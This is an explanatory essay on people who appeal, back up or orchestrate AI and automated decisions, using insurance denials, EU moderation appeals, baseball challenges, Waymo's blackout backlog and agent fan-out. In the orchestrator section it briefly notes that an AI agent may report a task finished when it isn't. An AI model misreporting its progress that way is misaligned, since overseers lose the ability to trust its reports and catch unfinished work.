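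The same numbers illustrate Cohen and colleagues' fourth reason. If the reviewer checked all 10,000 refusals with the same accuracy, she would correct 400 wrong ones but also reverse 475 right ones, leaving 575 errors, more than the original 500. If she reviews only appeals, about 470 errors remain. Even a fairly careful reviewer introduces more errors than she corrects when nearly every decision she sees is right, and appeals help by sending her cases in which errors are more common.

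This comparison counts both kinds of error equally. Checking everything would correct 360 more wrongful refusals than appeals do, but it would also lead to about 466 more bad loans. If a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a bad loan, checking everything does less harm, before counting the reviewer's time. A lender might not consider wrongful refusals that much worse, but someone deciding who gets a disability benefit may well do so.

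### Health insurance in the United States

Few people appeal when an American health insurer refuses to pay. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans that individuals buy through the federal site HealthCare.gov. In 2024, the insurers offering these plans denied about 85 million in-network claims, or 19% of them. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of the denials, about 0.3%. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered, although its totals give 63%. By either figure, a little over a third of appeals succeeded.

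The reversals amount to about 0.1% of the 85 million denials. This is the minimum described above, and the true error rate could lie almost anywhere above it. We can't assume that a third of all denials were wrong, because patients may appeal only when they have a strong case or a large bill. Many also don't know their options. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of people with these plans knew that they could take a dispute to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

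Some denials also get fixed without an appeal. If an insurer rejects a claim because of a misspelt name, the clinic can correct the name and resubmit the claim, which doesn't count as denied if the insurer then pays it. If the clinic files a new claim instead, the old one still counts as denied even after the insurer pays the new one. Administrative problems made up 25% of the reasons insurers gave for denials. Lack of medical necessity, where a doctor's second opinion would presumably help most, made up 5%.

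Patients who lose an appeal can sometimes ask for an external review. They did so at least 5,881 times, about once for every 14,000 denials. The federal data don't show how many they won, because the government withholds small numbers. KFF cites a study of four states in which external reviewers overturned almost half of the denials. Those patients had usually already lost at least one appeal, so they are an even less typical group.

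Nobody outside the insurers can tell how many of these appeals challenge decisions made by AI. According to KFF, insurers already process claims with proprietary automated systems that are largely unknown to the public. The figures show how an appeals process performs when few people use it, but not whether people correct AI decisions better than human ones.

### Content moderation in the European Union

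The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users of online platforms two levels of appeal. They can complain to the platform about its decision, and they can go to an independent out-of-court body. The decision might be to remove a post, suspend an account, or leave up somebody else's post after a report.

AI's share of the first decisions is clearest for TikTok. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined platforms' records for the second half of 2025. TikTok had marked 91% of its moderation actions as fully automated. Meta classified none of its individual records as fully automated, although its summary reports for Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its actions as not automated, even though it took them almost instantly. So complaints about TikTok's moderation are mostly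 appeals against software decisions, but the records for Meta and X are too inconsistent to tell.

#### Complaints to the platform

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, which include 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, or roughly 250,000 a day. Platforms wholly or partly reversed the decision in 39.1% of them. The counts don't show how much of the review was done by people.

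The worked example shows why the reversal rate isn't a "self-graded error rate", though Maynard calls it the closest thing to one in the DSA. The differences between companies show this too. TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions, YouTube 9.6% and the shopping site SHEIN 93.5%. It's hard to believe that SHEIN gets nine decisions in ten wrong. Perhaps many sellers complain only once they can supply a missing document, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes, receives weaker complaints or is less willing to admit its mistakes.

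TikTok's figures allow a rough check of its accuracy. It reported a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation, meaning only 2.4% of the posts it acted against hadn't broken the rules. Trujillo and colleagues count about 259 million actions that TikTok reported taking on its own initiative under its terms of service in those six months. If 2.4% of those were wrong, TikTok made about 6.2 million errors. But it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, which is more than that, and not everyone with a good case will have complained.

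The two numbers may not cover the same decisions. Some complaints could concern older removals or posts that TikTok left up, and TikTok may have restored posts that did break its rules. The 97.6% may also be too high. An outsider can't tell which of these explanations is right, but the comparison is more useful than either percentage alone.

#### Out-of-court bodies

Far fewer disputes reach an independent judge. Maynard counts 14,989 in the same six months, or about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 that ended in a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. Earlier in 2025, the Commission's figure was 52%, based on a smaller set of disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

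A high success rate at this level may have little to do with anybody's judgement. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one of the largest bodies, which made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026:

- In 1,193 cases it looked at the content and agreed with the platform.
- In 1,714 cases it looked at the content and disagreed.
- In 7,378 cases the platform didn't supply the content, so the user won by default.

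Users therefore won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which someone reviewed the content. Most of the default decisions involved suspended accounts, for which platforms rarely sent the post that had led to the suspension. Users won only 35% of the few suspension cases that the Appeals Centre could review.

Another body, User Rights, had similar results. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. Two of the article's authors work for User Rights, and the Appeals Centre also reported on itself, so both bodies have an interest in showing that platforms make many mistakes.

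How often users win also depends on who files the disputes. The Appeals Centre sided with users more often over posts that platforms had left up (63%) than over posts they had removed (52%). But campaign groups filed a large share of the disputes over posts left up. Three organisations that work against hate speech accounted for over 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 reviewed cases, and they won 68% of theirs. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84%. These groups know the platforms' rules and can choose clear violations, so their results are weak evidence about an average report. In many of digiQ's cases, an automated filter had missed the post or the platform hadn't assessed it at all, so there may have been no real first decision to appeal.

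Winning doesn't always help either, since the decisions aren't binding. An appeals judge whose rulings the primary party can ignore is closer to an adviser. The Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' disputes and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. User Rights found that TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so nothing had to change.

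### Baseball's challenge system

In 2026 Major League Baseball (MLB) introduced appeals in the opposite direction, from a human to a machine. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire behind him calls it a strike if it crossed the strike zone, an imaginary area above home plate, and a ball if it didn't. The umpire still calls every pitch, but players can challenge a call, as tennis players could with line calls, and a camera-based tracking system makes the final decision.

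The *ABS Dashboard* on Baseball Savant, MLB's statistics site, sets out the rules for challenging a call. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge, without involving managers or coaches. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the tracking system confirms the umpire's call. A team with none left gets one more at the start of each extra inning. The strike zone is 17 inches wide, the width of the plate, and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, or about 19 to 39 inches above the ground for a six-foot batter.

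By mid-June, players had made 4,452 challenges and the tracker had overturned 53.3% of the challenged calls, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026). The rate was nearly the same on opening weekend, when the tracker overturned 54% of 175 challenged calls, according to TSN's *MLB reveals 54 per cent overturn rate after opening weekend* (2026).

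The 54% overturn rate covers only the calls that players challenged. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reports that, three weeks into the season, players were challenging about 2.6% of ball and strike calls, or four per game. Umpires were therefore wrong on at least 1.4% of all calls. The real error rate must be higher, because players let some bad calls pass. Unlike an insurer, MLB can find that rate without an audit, because the same technology already tracks pitches for its statistics.

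Baseball also shows how much the reversal rate depends on who appeals. Catchers won 59.4% of their challenges and pitchers 34.8%. Both challenge pitches that the umpire called balls, with the same umpires and tracker. Catchers probably have a better view of where the pitch went. Pitchers made only 92 challenges, so their figure is imprecise, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance alone.

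The limit on challenges makes players selective. Let *p* be the chance that the umpire was wrong, *G* the value of getting the call changed and *L* the value of the challenge the team would lose if he was right. A challenge is worthwhile when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the call and the challenge are worth the same, the player should be more than 50% sure. If the call is worth four times as much, 20% is enough. With unlimited challenges, *L* would be zero and players would dispute anything with a chance of success. The tracker would then correct more errors, and the share of successful challenges would probably fall. A low reversal rate can thus be a sign that appealing is easy.

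### Who may appeal, and at what price

| | Insurance appeal | Complaint to a platform | Out-of-court body | Baseball challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal | The patient | The user affected, or whoever reported the post | The same people, and organisations | The batter, pitcher or catcher |
| Price of appealing | Time and paperwork | Time, and possible suspension for repeated unfounded complaints | Little or no money, but often weeks of waiting | One of two challenges, if the umpire was right |
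| What the reviewer can learn that the first decider didn't know | Medical records or corrected paperwork | The user's explanation | The user's explanation, though often not the post itself | A precise measurement of the pitch |
| What a win does | The insurer pays | The platform changes its decision | The platform may ignore it | The call changes at once |

Baseball's penalty for a failed challenge is a version of the loser-pays rule that Cohen and colleagues suggest. It works in baseball because a catcher sees the pitch and has a good idea whether the umpire was wrong. A refused borrower may have no idea why the software scored her at 37. If she had to pay for a failed appeal, she might give up even though she was right. Cohen and colleagues make the choice of rules depend on how well the people deciding whether to appeal can judge their own case.

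A flat fee improves the mix of appeals only if it deters people with weak cases more than people with strong ones. If it halved both groups of appeals in the worked example, the reviewer would have half as much work, but 21% of appeals would still succeed and 480 errors would remain instead of 460. Platforms use a harsher deterrent, suspending users who repeatedly make plainly unfounded complaints. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in six months, over 90% of them at YouTube. Some of those users were presumably wasting the reviewers' time, but we can't tell from the total how many also had a good case.

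The third row has a different kind of new information, a more precise measurement of the same pitch. That is enough to decide the appeal because the rules define a strike by measurements. The tracker's result doesn't depend on arguments or the umpire's view. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, want a human appeals judge because she can hear things the AI never knew, including an argument that its rule is unfair. Software is well suited to deciding appeals when the question is as narrow as whether a pitch was a strike, but it would be a poor judge of whether a joke on Facebook was hateful, because nobody has defined hatefulness by measurements.

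### The burden on the people harmed

Appeals make the victims of a mistake responsible for getting it fixed. They have to know that somebody made a decision about them, suspect that it was wrong, find out how to complain and have the energy to do it. Everyone in a baseball game sees the call and knows the rules, unlike many of the people Michigan's MIDAS system accused of fraud.

In the worked example, 450 of the 500 wrongly refused applicants never appeal. A perfect reviewer would correct only ten more wrongful refusals, while doubling the number of wrongly refused applicants who appeal would correct 40 more. An organisation that wants its appeals to correct more errors should therefore usually improve access to appeals before it improves the quality of review.

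Access to appeals is often poor even when the law guarantees it. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reports that platforms gave incomplete feedback, omitted reference numbers and sometimes had no internal complaint procedure. Some out-of-court bodies took months to respond. The findings come from 301 reports of criminal content to five platforms, followed by 134 internal complaints and 50 out-of-court proceedings. HateAid campaigns on the issue and its cases aren't a random sample, but its staff have legal expertise, so an ordinary user would probably find the process harder. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta's process for challenging moderation decisions doesn't comply with the Digital Services Act.

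Organisations can take on some of the work of appealing. The groups that file hate speech disputes in bulk spare the targets from arguing each case, and Cohen and colleagues' appeal assistants would do something similar for patients. This helps most when outsiders can see the harm, as with a public post. It helps less with loan refusals, because campaign groups can't see which borrowers a lender has refused.

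Because of this objection, appeals shouldn't be the only safeguard where people can't easily recognise a wrong decision, or where it does serious harm before anyone can reverse it. Appeals are still worth having, since an applicant with a broken-leg cue may be the only person who knows about it. The lender can also use successful appeals to find other wrong refusals. If an applicant wins because the software misread a self-employed person's payslips, the lender can search its other refusals for the same fault and reopen them without waiting for complaints. If the 40 successful appeals in the example exposed the causes of half the remaining errors, reopening those cases would help up to 230 more people, nearly six times as many as the appeals themselves.

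## What does a backup do?

A backup takes over work that is still under way, so she can't wait for a complaint as an appeals judge does. One of three events brings her in:

- The primary party fails. If the lender's software crashes, somebody else has to decide the 45 or so applications that arrive each working day.
- The primary party runs out of time. A company might give its coding agent an hour for a job and pass anything unfinished to a programmer.
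- The primary party asks for help, as a self-driving car might when it can't tell whether a road is closed.

Each trigger misses some kinds of failure. An AI that is wrong but confident won't ask for help. A time limit catches an agent that is stuck, but not one that finishes quickly but does the work badly. A crash is obvious, but software that keeps running while it misreads payslips looks fine until somebody checks its output.

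A successful handover has five requirements:

- Somebody or something detects the trouble. At Wimbledon in 2025, the umpire didn't know that part of the electronic line-calling system was off, a failure that a later section covers.
- The backup has time to take over before the harm occurs.
- She knows the situation, including what the primary party has already done.
- She has the skill to do the work, even if she hasn't practised it for months.
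- She is free to do it. A loan officer with a full day of her own files can't also decide the software's.

### Taking over or stopping safely

SAE J3016, an engineering standard for automated driving, defines levels of automation from 0 to 5. In the standard, "fallback" means the response when the automated system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle, for example when heavy snow begins. The main difference between levels 3 and 4 is who provides the fallback.

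At level 3, the car does all the driving in suitable conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when the car alerts her. She may look away from the road, but she can't sleep. At level 4, the car provides its own fallback. If it can't continue, it brings itself to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, preferably at the side of the road.

A level 3 design relies on a person who can meet all five requirements within seconds. United Nations rules on automated lane keeping generally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop automatically. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in that time, while the driver puts down her phone, works out why the car has alerted her and looks at the traffic. Because these rules also require an automatic stop, some level 3 cars can stop safely too. They remain level 3 if their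 design relies on the driver to respond.

Other systems offer the same choice. When the lender's software fails, for example, the lender can pass applications to its officers at once or hold them until the software works again. Holding them is equivalent to a safe stop and suits decisions that can wait, but an applicant who needs the money by Friday may lose the house she was buying.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

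In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes it hard for people to be good backups, writing mainly about operators of industrial plants. Designers consider people unreliable, so they automate as much as they can and leave the rest to operators. Operators therefore get the rarest and hardest cases, without the routine work that used to keep them in practice.

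A backup also knows less about the current state of the system. An operator who controls a plant by hand learns how it is behaving that day. Bainbridge noted that some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A backup who has to take over in an emergency can't do that. She can't prepare by watching the automation all day either, because people can't maintain effective attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

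Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, which their successors would never have done. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

Automation can still make a plant safer overall, even if operators handle a larger share of the remaining emergencies badly. Suppose it reduces emergencies from 100 a year to 10, while the share handled badly rises from 10% to 30%. The number of badly handled emergencies still falls from 10 to 3. But a manager who expected the operators to perform as well as before would have predicted only one, and might have spent too little on training.

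### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Direct evidence of skill loss from AI is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found such evidence in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

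The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the difference.

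A later Norwegian trial didn't find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. Its outcome was the number of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a less established measure than the adenoma detection rate.

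| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection with AI | Not part of the comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Detection without AI, after exposure | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Was AI still in use for other patients? | Yes | No | No |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their overall detection rate also looks higher after the AI was removed than before, but the three doctors with the lowest rates did few examinations in that phase. The difference almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination.

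Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the study measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If this explanation is right, the Polish result is more relevant to backups, because they normally have automation and must suddenly do without it.

The two results also conflict less than they seem. The Norwegian trial included only six experienced doctors, of whom three got better and three got worse. Its confidence interval for them can't rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one.

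Both studies test only Bainbridge's claim about skill, under fairly mild conditions. The doctors still performed every examination themselves, while software pointed out places to look. Someone who hands over a whole task gets far less practice. The studies also measured routine examinations, so they don't show how well a doctor handles a rare emergency after months of relying on AI.

### Human takeovers at Alibaba

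*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 17-day experiment with backups who did stay in practice, run in August 2024 at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent and 345 to work without it.

A simple chatbot first tried to solve each customer's problem. The chats it couldn't resolve went to the workers, and Alibaba classified only about 6% of these as standard enough for the AI agent. In the AI group, the agent answered the standard chats while a worker supervised, and the worker handled the rest herself. In the comparison group, workers handled both kinds.

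Two algorithms monitored the agent's chats. One checked the customer's messages for signs of frustration, and the other checked for requests the agent could no longer handle. Either could transfer the chat to the worker, who could also take over on her own initiative. Once she took over, she finished the chat.

Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that workers in the comparison group had handled from the start:

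| Reason for the takeover | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request beyond the agent's ability | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Frustration detected by the algorithm | 9% | 50% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Worker's own initiative | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points fewer, on weak evidence | 0.52 lower |
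| No takeover | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

The durations here differ from those in the paper, which reads the coefficients of a logarithmic model directly as percentages. The table converts them.

People finished almost two-thirds of the chats that Alibaba had considered suitable for the agent. When the problem was technical, they did about as well as if they had handled the whole chat, though it took longer. They did much worse with frustrated customers.

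Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to timing. The algorithm usually detected frustration late in the chat, when the customer was already angry. Workers then seem to have tried less hard. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after these takeovers, compared with 10.0 after technical ones, and were less proactive, though about equally empathetic. They may have thought the customer could no longer be helped. The quality bonus apparently didn't apply to this kind of chat, so they had little financial reason to persist, but that was equally true of the technical takeovers.

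The comparison probably makes the late takeovers look worse than they were. Wang and colleagues matched chats partly on the tone of the customer's first message. The second row includes only chats in which the customer later became frustrated, while many of the matched customers will have stayed calm. Some of the 0.93-point gap is therefore due to the customers' frustration, regardless of who handled the chat. To measure the effect of a takeover, Alibaba would have to leave a random share of the flagged chats with the agent and compare the results.

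Random assignment of workers gives firmer evidence about the whole system. Ratings fell by 0.41 points for the chats suitable for the agent. They rose by 0.09 points for the rest, apparently because workers had more attention for those chats and switched away from them less often. Across all chats, service was about 3% faster, and ratings did not change significantly.

Alibaba could have some workers only supervise the agent, so that they notice trouble sooner. Wang and colleagues warn that these workers would spend their days with angry customers and gradually lose touch with ordinary service work, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

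### How many backups are enough?

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless vehicles, and each needs three minutes of help every ten hours. Together they need 3,000 minutes of help every 600 minutes, so five operators are busy on average. Five wouldn't be enough, because requests arrive unevenly and the queue would keep growing. Ten operators could answer about 96% of requests immediately, according to a standard queueing formula, provided that vehicles run into trouble independently.

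Suppose that a power cut makes 200 vehicles request help at the same time. They need 600 minutes of help in total, so the ten operators take an hour to help them all, and the average vehicle waits almost half an hour. If the other 800 vehicles keep requesting help at their usual rate, they occupy four of the operators, and clearing the queue takes 100 minutes. To clear it in six minutes, the company would need 100 operators for the 200 vehicles alone, twenty times the number its average load requires.

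Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a real surge of this kind in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Its cars are level 4, and its remote agents neither drive them nor watch them continuously. When a car's software has low confidence, it sends a question to an agent and may use or reject the answer. SAE J3016 calls this remote assistance and doesn't count it as fallback, because its purpose is to let the trip continue. The agents are still backups in the sense used here, since they step in when the car requests help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

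That day, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the spike in requests created a backlog.

In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the outage began to affect signals around noon and that its cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and agents took longer to answer, which left some cars waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

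Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times and that at least three cars hindered emergency services, including an ambulance that was delayed by 40 minutes. SFCTA also states that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably confused stops with cars.

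When a robotaxi can't determine how to proceed, waiting may be the safest option for its passengers, but hundreds of cars waiting at once can block a street. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Agents might therefore have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request as independent.

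It isn't clear why the backlog became so large. Waymo told Senator Markey that an agent typically spends seconds on a request (letter published by Markey's office, 2026). If 70 agents had been free and each request took ten seconds, they could have answered 420 a minute, enough for every car in the area to ask for help every two minutes. Requests must have taken much longer than usual, come very often, or reached far fewer agents. Outsiders can't tell which; *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the same office, found that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

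Hiring enough agents for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Waymo has instead tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests, and it gets an alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. This makes sense when many requests are for the same fact, because one person who knows about the power cut can supply it to all the cars. But the cars then cross more dark intersections without a human check, including any where something else is wrong.

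Tesla has a different last resort. It told Senator Markey that its remote operators can drive a stuck car themselves, at up to 10 mph, which avoids sending somebody to move it.

Even a backup with time to answer can be wrong. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin in January 2026. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, though there was no crash. All seven companies had assured Senator Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car stopped correctly and then followed its backup's bad advice.

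### Software as the backup

Software can also be the backup while a person does the work. It doesn't get bored or lose practice, and one copy can watch each driver or pilot, so it avoids several problems of human backups. But it is more likely to fail at detecting trouble and understanding the situation.

Automatic emergency braking measures how fast a car is closing on whatever is in front of it. It usually warns the driver first and brakes if she doesn't react. In a 2017 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Jessica Cicchino found that cars with both the warning and the braking hit the vehicle in front about half as often as cars without them. Braking for no reason can cause a crash from behind, so designers must balance missed dangers against false alarms. Braking only when a collision is nearly certain means fewer false alarms, but it may only soften the impact.

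An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup has to finish the flight. Garmin's Autoland, which American regulators first certified in 2020, does this for some small aircraft. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself when the pilot stops responding. It chooses a runway, informs air traffic control, lands and brings the aircraft to a halt. It has to do much more than emergency braking, but it rarely has to interpret a subtle situation, because it is obvious that a pilot who has collapsed can't fly.

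In medicine, an AI can act as an extra reader after the radiologists have finished. Ng, Oberije and colleagues tested this in Hungarian breast screening (*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer*, 2023). Two radiologists read each examination as usual. The software then flagged some of the examinations they had cleared, and a person looked at those again.

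This process found between 0.7 and 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women, depending on the phase of the rollout. People reread 7% to 11% of all examinations, or roughly 45 to 160 for each extra cancer. Most false alarms added only reading time, since the process recalled just 1.6 to 3 more women per 1,000. In PRAIM, the 2,233 safety-net alerts that radiologists saw led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts.

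False alarms do more harm when they lead directly to treatment. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of AI in colonoscopy, reports that AI helps doctors find more adenomas but also leads them to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, whose removal may not help prevent cancer. The extra removals add laboratory costs and worry patients.

An AI backup can also weaken the skills of the person it supports. In the Polish colonoscopy study, the software only assisted doctors, who were still primary for every examination. If the fall in detection was real, using the software made them worse at working without it, as they would have to if it failed.

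### What each kind of backup tends to miss

| Backup | Usual trigger | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person behind an AI | A request or an alert | Confident errors, trouble detected too late, and requests in a sudden surge |
| An automatic safe stop | A fault, lost contact or unsuitable conditions | Harm caused by stopping |
| Emergency braking | An imminent collision | Obstacles that its sensors don't recognise |
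| Emergency landing | A button or an unresponsive pilot | Bad decisions by a pilot who still responds |
| An AI extra reader | Disagreement with the radiologists | Cancers that also look normal to the software, and correct alerts that radiologists reject |

A backup helps most when it is good at the cases the primary party gets wrong, and its overall accuracy can be misleading about this. The software in the MASAI trial gave its top score to about 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found, but only 45% of those that appeared between screenings. Suppose radiologists miss 20 cancers and the software flags every case to which it gives its top score. Someone relying on the 87% figure would expect about 3 of the 20 to remain unflagged, but at the 45% rate, 11 would.

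The lender can make the same mistake if it tests its backup officers only on ordinary applications, most of which the software already gets right. The test should include applications the software got wrong, and a day when the software is down and all 45 files arrive at once.

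## What does an orchestrator do?

A backup joins a job that somebody else has organised, whereas an orchestrator organises it. Suppose the lender's software keeps misreading the payslips of self-employed applicants, and an engineer puts several AI agents to work on a replacement for the faulty part. Her job has six steps:

1. She splits the goal. One agent writes the new payslip reader, another collects payslips to test it on, and a third looks for refusals that the old reader caused. If she forgets a part, such as handwritten payslips, probably nobody will do it.
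2. She chooses the workers. She might give the hardest part to a more expensive model, and ask a loan officer to work out the correct income on 50 difficult payslips.
3. She sets permissions. The agents can read copies of old applications, but they can't change live decisions or send documents outside the company.
4. She tracks progress. Test results are better evidence than the agents' own reports, since an agent may report that it has finished when it hasn't.
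5. She resolves conflicts. Two agents may edit the same file, or one may record income before tax and another after tax.
6. She accepts or rejects the results. If she accepts the new reader because it handles the 50 test payslips, she is betting that they resemble the ones applicants will send.

An orchestrator assigns parts of a job that have to fit together, so the job can fail even if every worker does well. A triager also assigns work, but each case is complete in itself.

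Engineers described much of this work long before AI agents existed. Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the ten-step scale of automation, studied "supervisory control", in which a person gives a computer occasional instructions and the computer runs a process by itself in between. He divided the person's work into five functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The engineer is planning when she splits the goal and chooses workers, and teaching when she gives the computer its instructions, which would include its permissions. She is monitoring when she tracks progress, and intervening when she settles a conflict or sends work back.

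Learning matches none of the six steps, because it happens between jobs or between rounds of one job. If an agent confuses pre-tax and after-tax income, the engineer can correct that file or change the instructions so that no agent repeats the mistake.

### How many agents can one person direct?

Robotics researchers call this number "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. (They prefer the term "interaction effort", because much of the work is mental and hard to time.)

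Each robot goes through a cycle of neglect and interaction, and it needs the person only during the interaction. The number of robots she can serve is therefore the length of the whole cycle divided by the interaction time:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a coding agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can direct 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. She spends 5 minutes with each, and the first agent needs her again just as she finishes with the fifth.

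*Fan-out*, a later paper by Olsen and Wood, uses a slightly different formula, dividing activity time by interaction time. Activity time is how long the robot makes progress between commands, including any time it keeps working during the interaction itself. A car keeps moving while its driver steers, but a factory robot stands still while somebody sets it up. A coding agent that has stopped to ask a question is more like the factory robot, so its activity time is 20 minutes and its fan-out is 4.

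The two answers are compatible. The person has five agents in rotation, of which four are working at any moment while she attends to the fifth. Here is what happens with other numbers of agents, if the timing is perfectly regular:

| Agents | Share of the person's time in use | Agents working at once, on average | How long each waits for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 2.4 | No wait |
| 5 | 100% | 4 | No wait |
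| 6 | 100% | 4 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | 4 | 25 minutes |

Beyond five, additional agents get no more work done. They only wait longer.

Waiting can also lower the fan-out itself. Suppose each agent waits another five minutes for a useful answer because the person first has to reread its work and remember what the task was. Those minutes take up her attention just as the interaction does, so the fan-out falls to 20/(5 + 5) + 1 = 3. This result is too low if the agent is waiting only because she is busy with another one, since that wait takes none of her time.

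Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, studied such delays with simulated drones. Drones waited while operators reoriented themselves, dealt with other drones in the queue, or failed to notice that a drone needed attention because they had lost track of the situation. Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because of the time lost when operators lost track. The number still fell by 36% in a highly automated system where operators handled only exceptions.

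#### Testing the formula

Olsen and Wood tested their formula with simulated robots that searched a maze. One type stopped at any obstacle, another bounced off and kept trying, and a third planned a route around obstacles that it could sense. Groups of eight people raced each other for cash prizes, because earlier volunteers had often made little effort. Each player had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and Olsen and Wood counted how many were moving on average:

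| Type of robot | Obstacles in 35% of the maze | Obstacles in 22% of the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The same person could direct about five planning robots in one maze and nine in an easier one, so fan-out isn't a fixed human limit. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites a range of eight to twelve robots from earlier work, but the number could easily differ for another task.

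The formula implies that interaction time should be the same for all three types of robot, since they had the same controls. In both tests it was, within statistical error. This supports the formula only indirectly, because Olsen and Wood couldn't observe interaction time and calculated it from the formula. But on a smaller screen, where players had to scroll, the simplest robots needed more interaction time than the others, and players could barely keep more than one of them moving.

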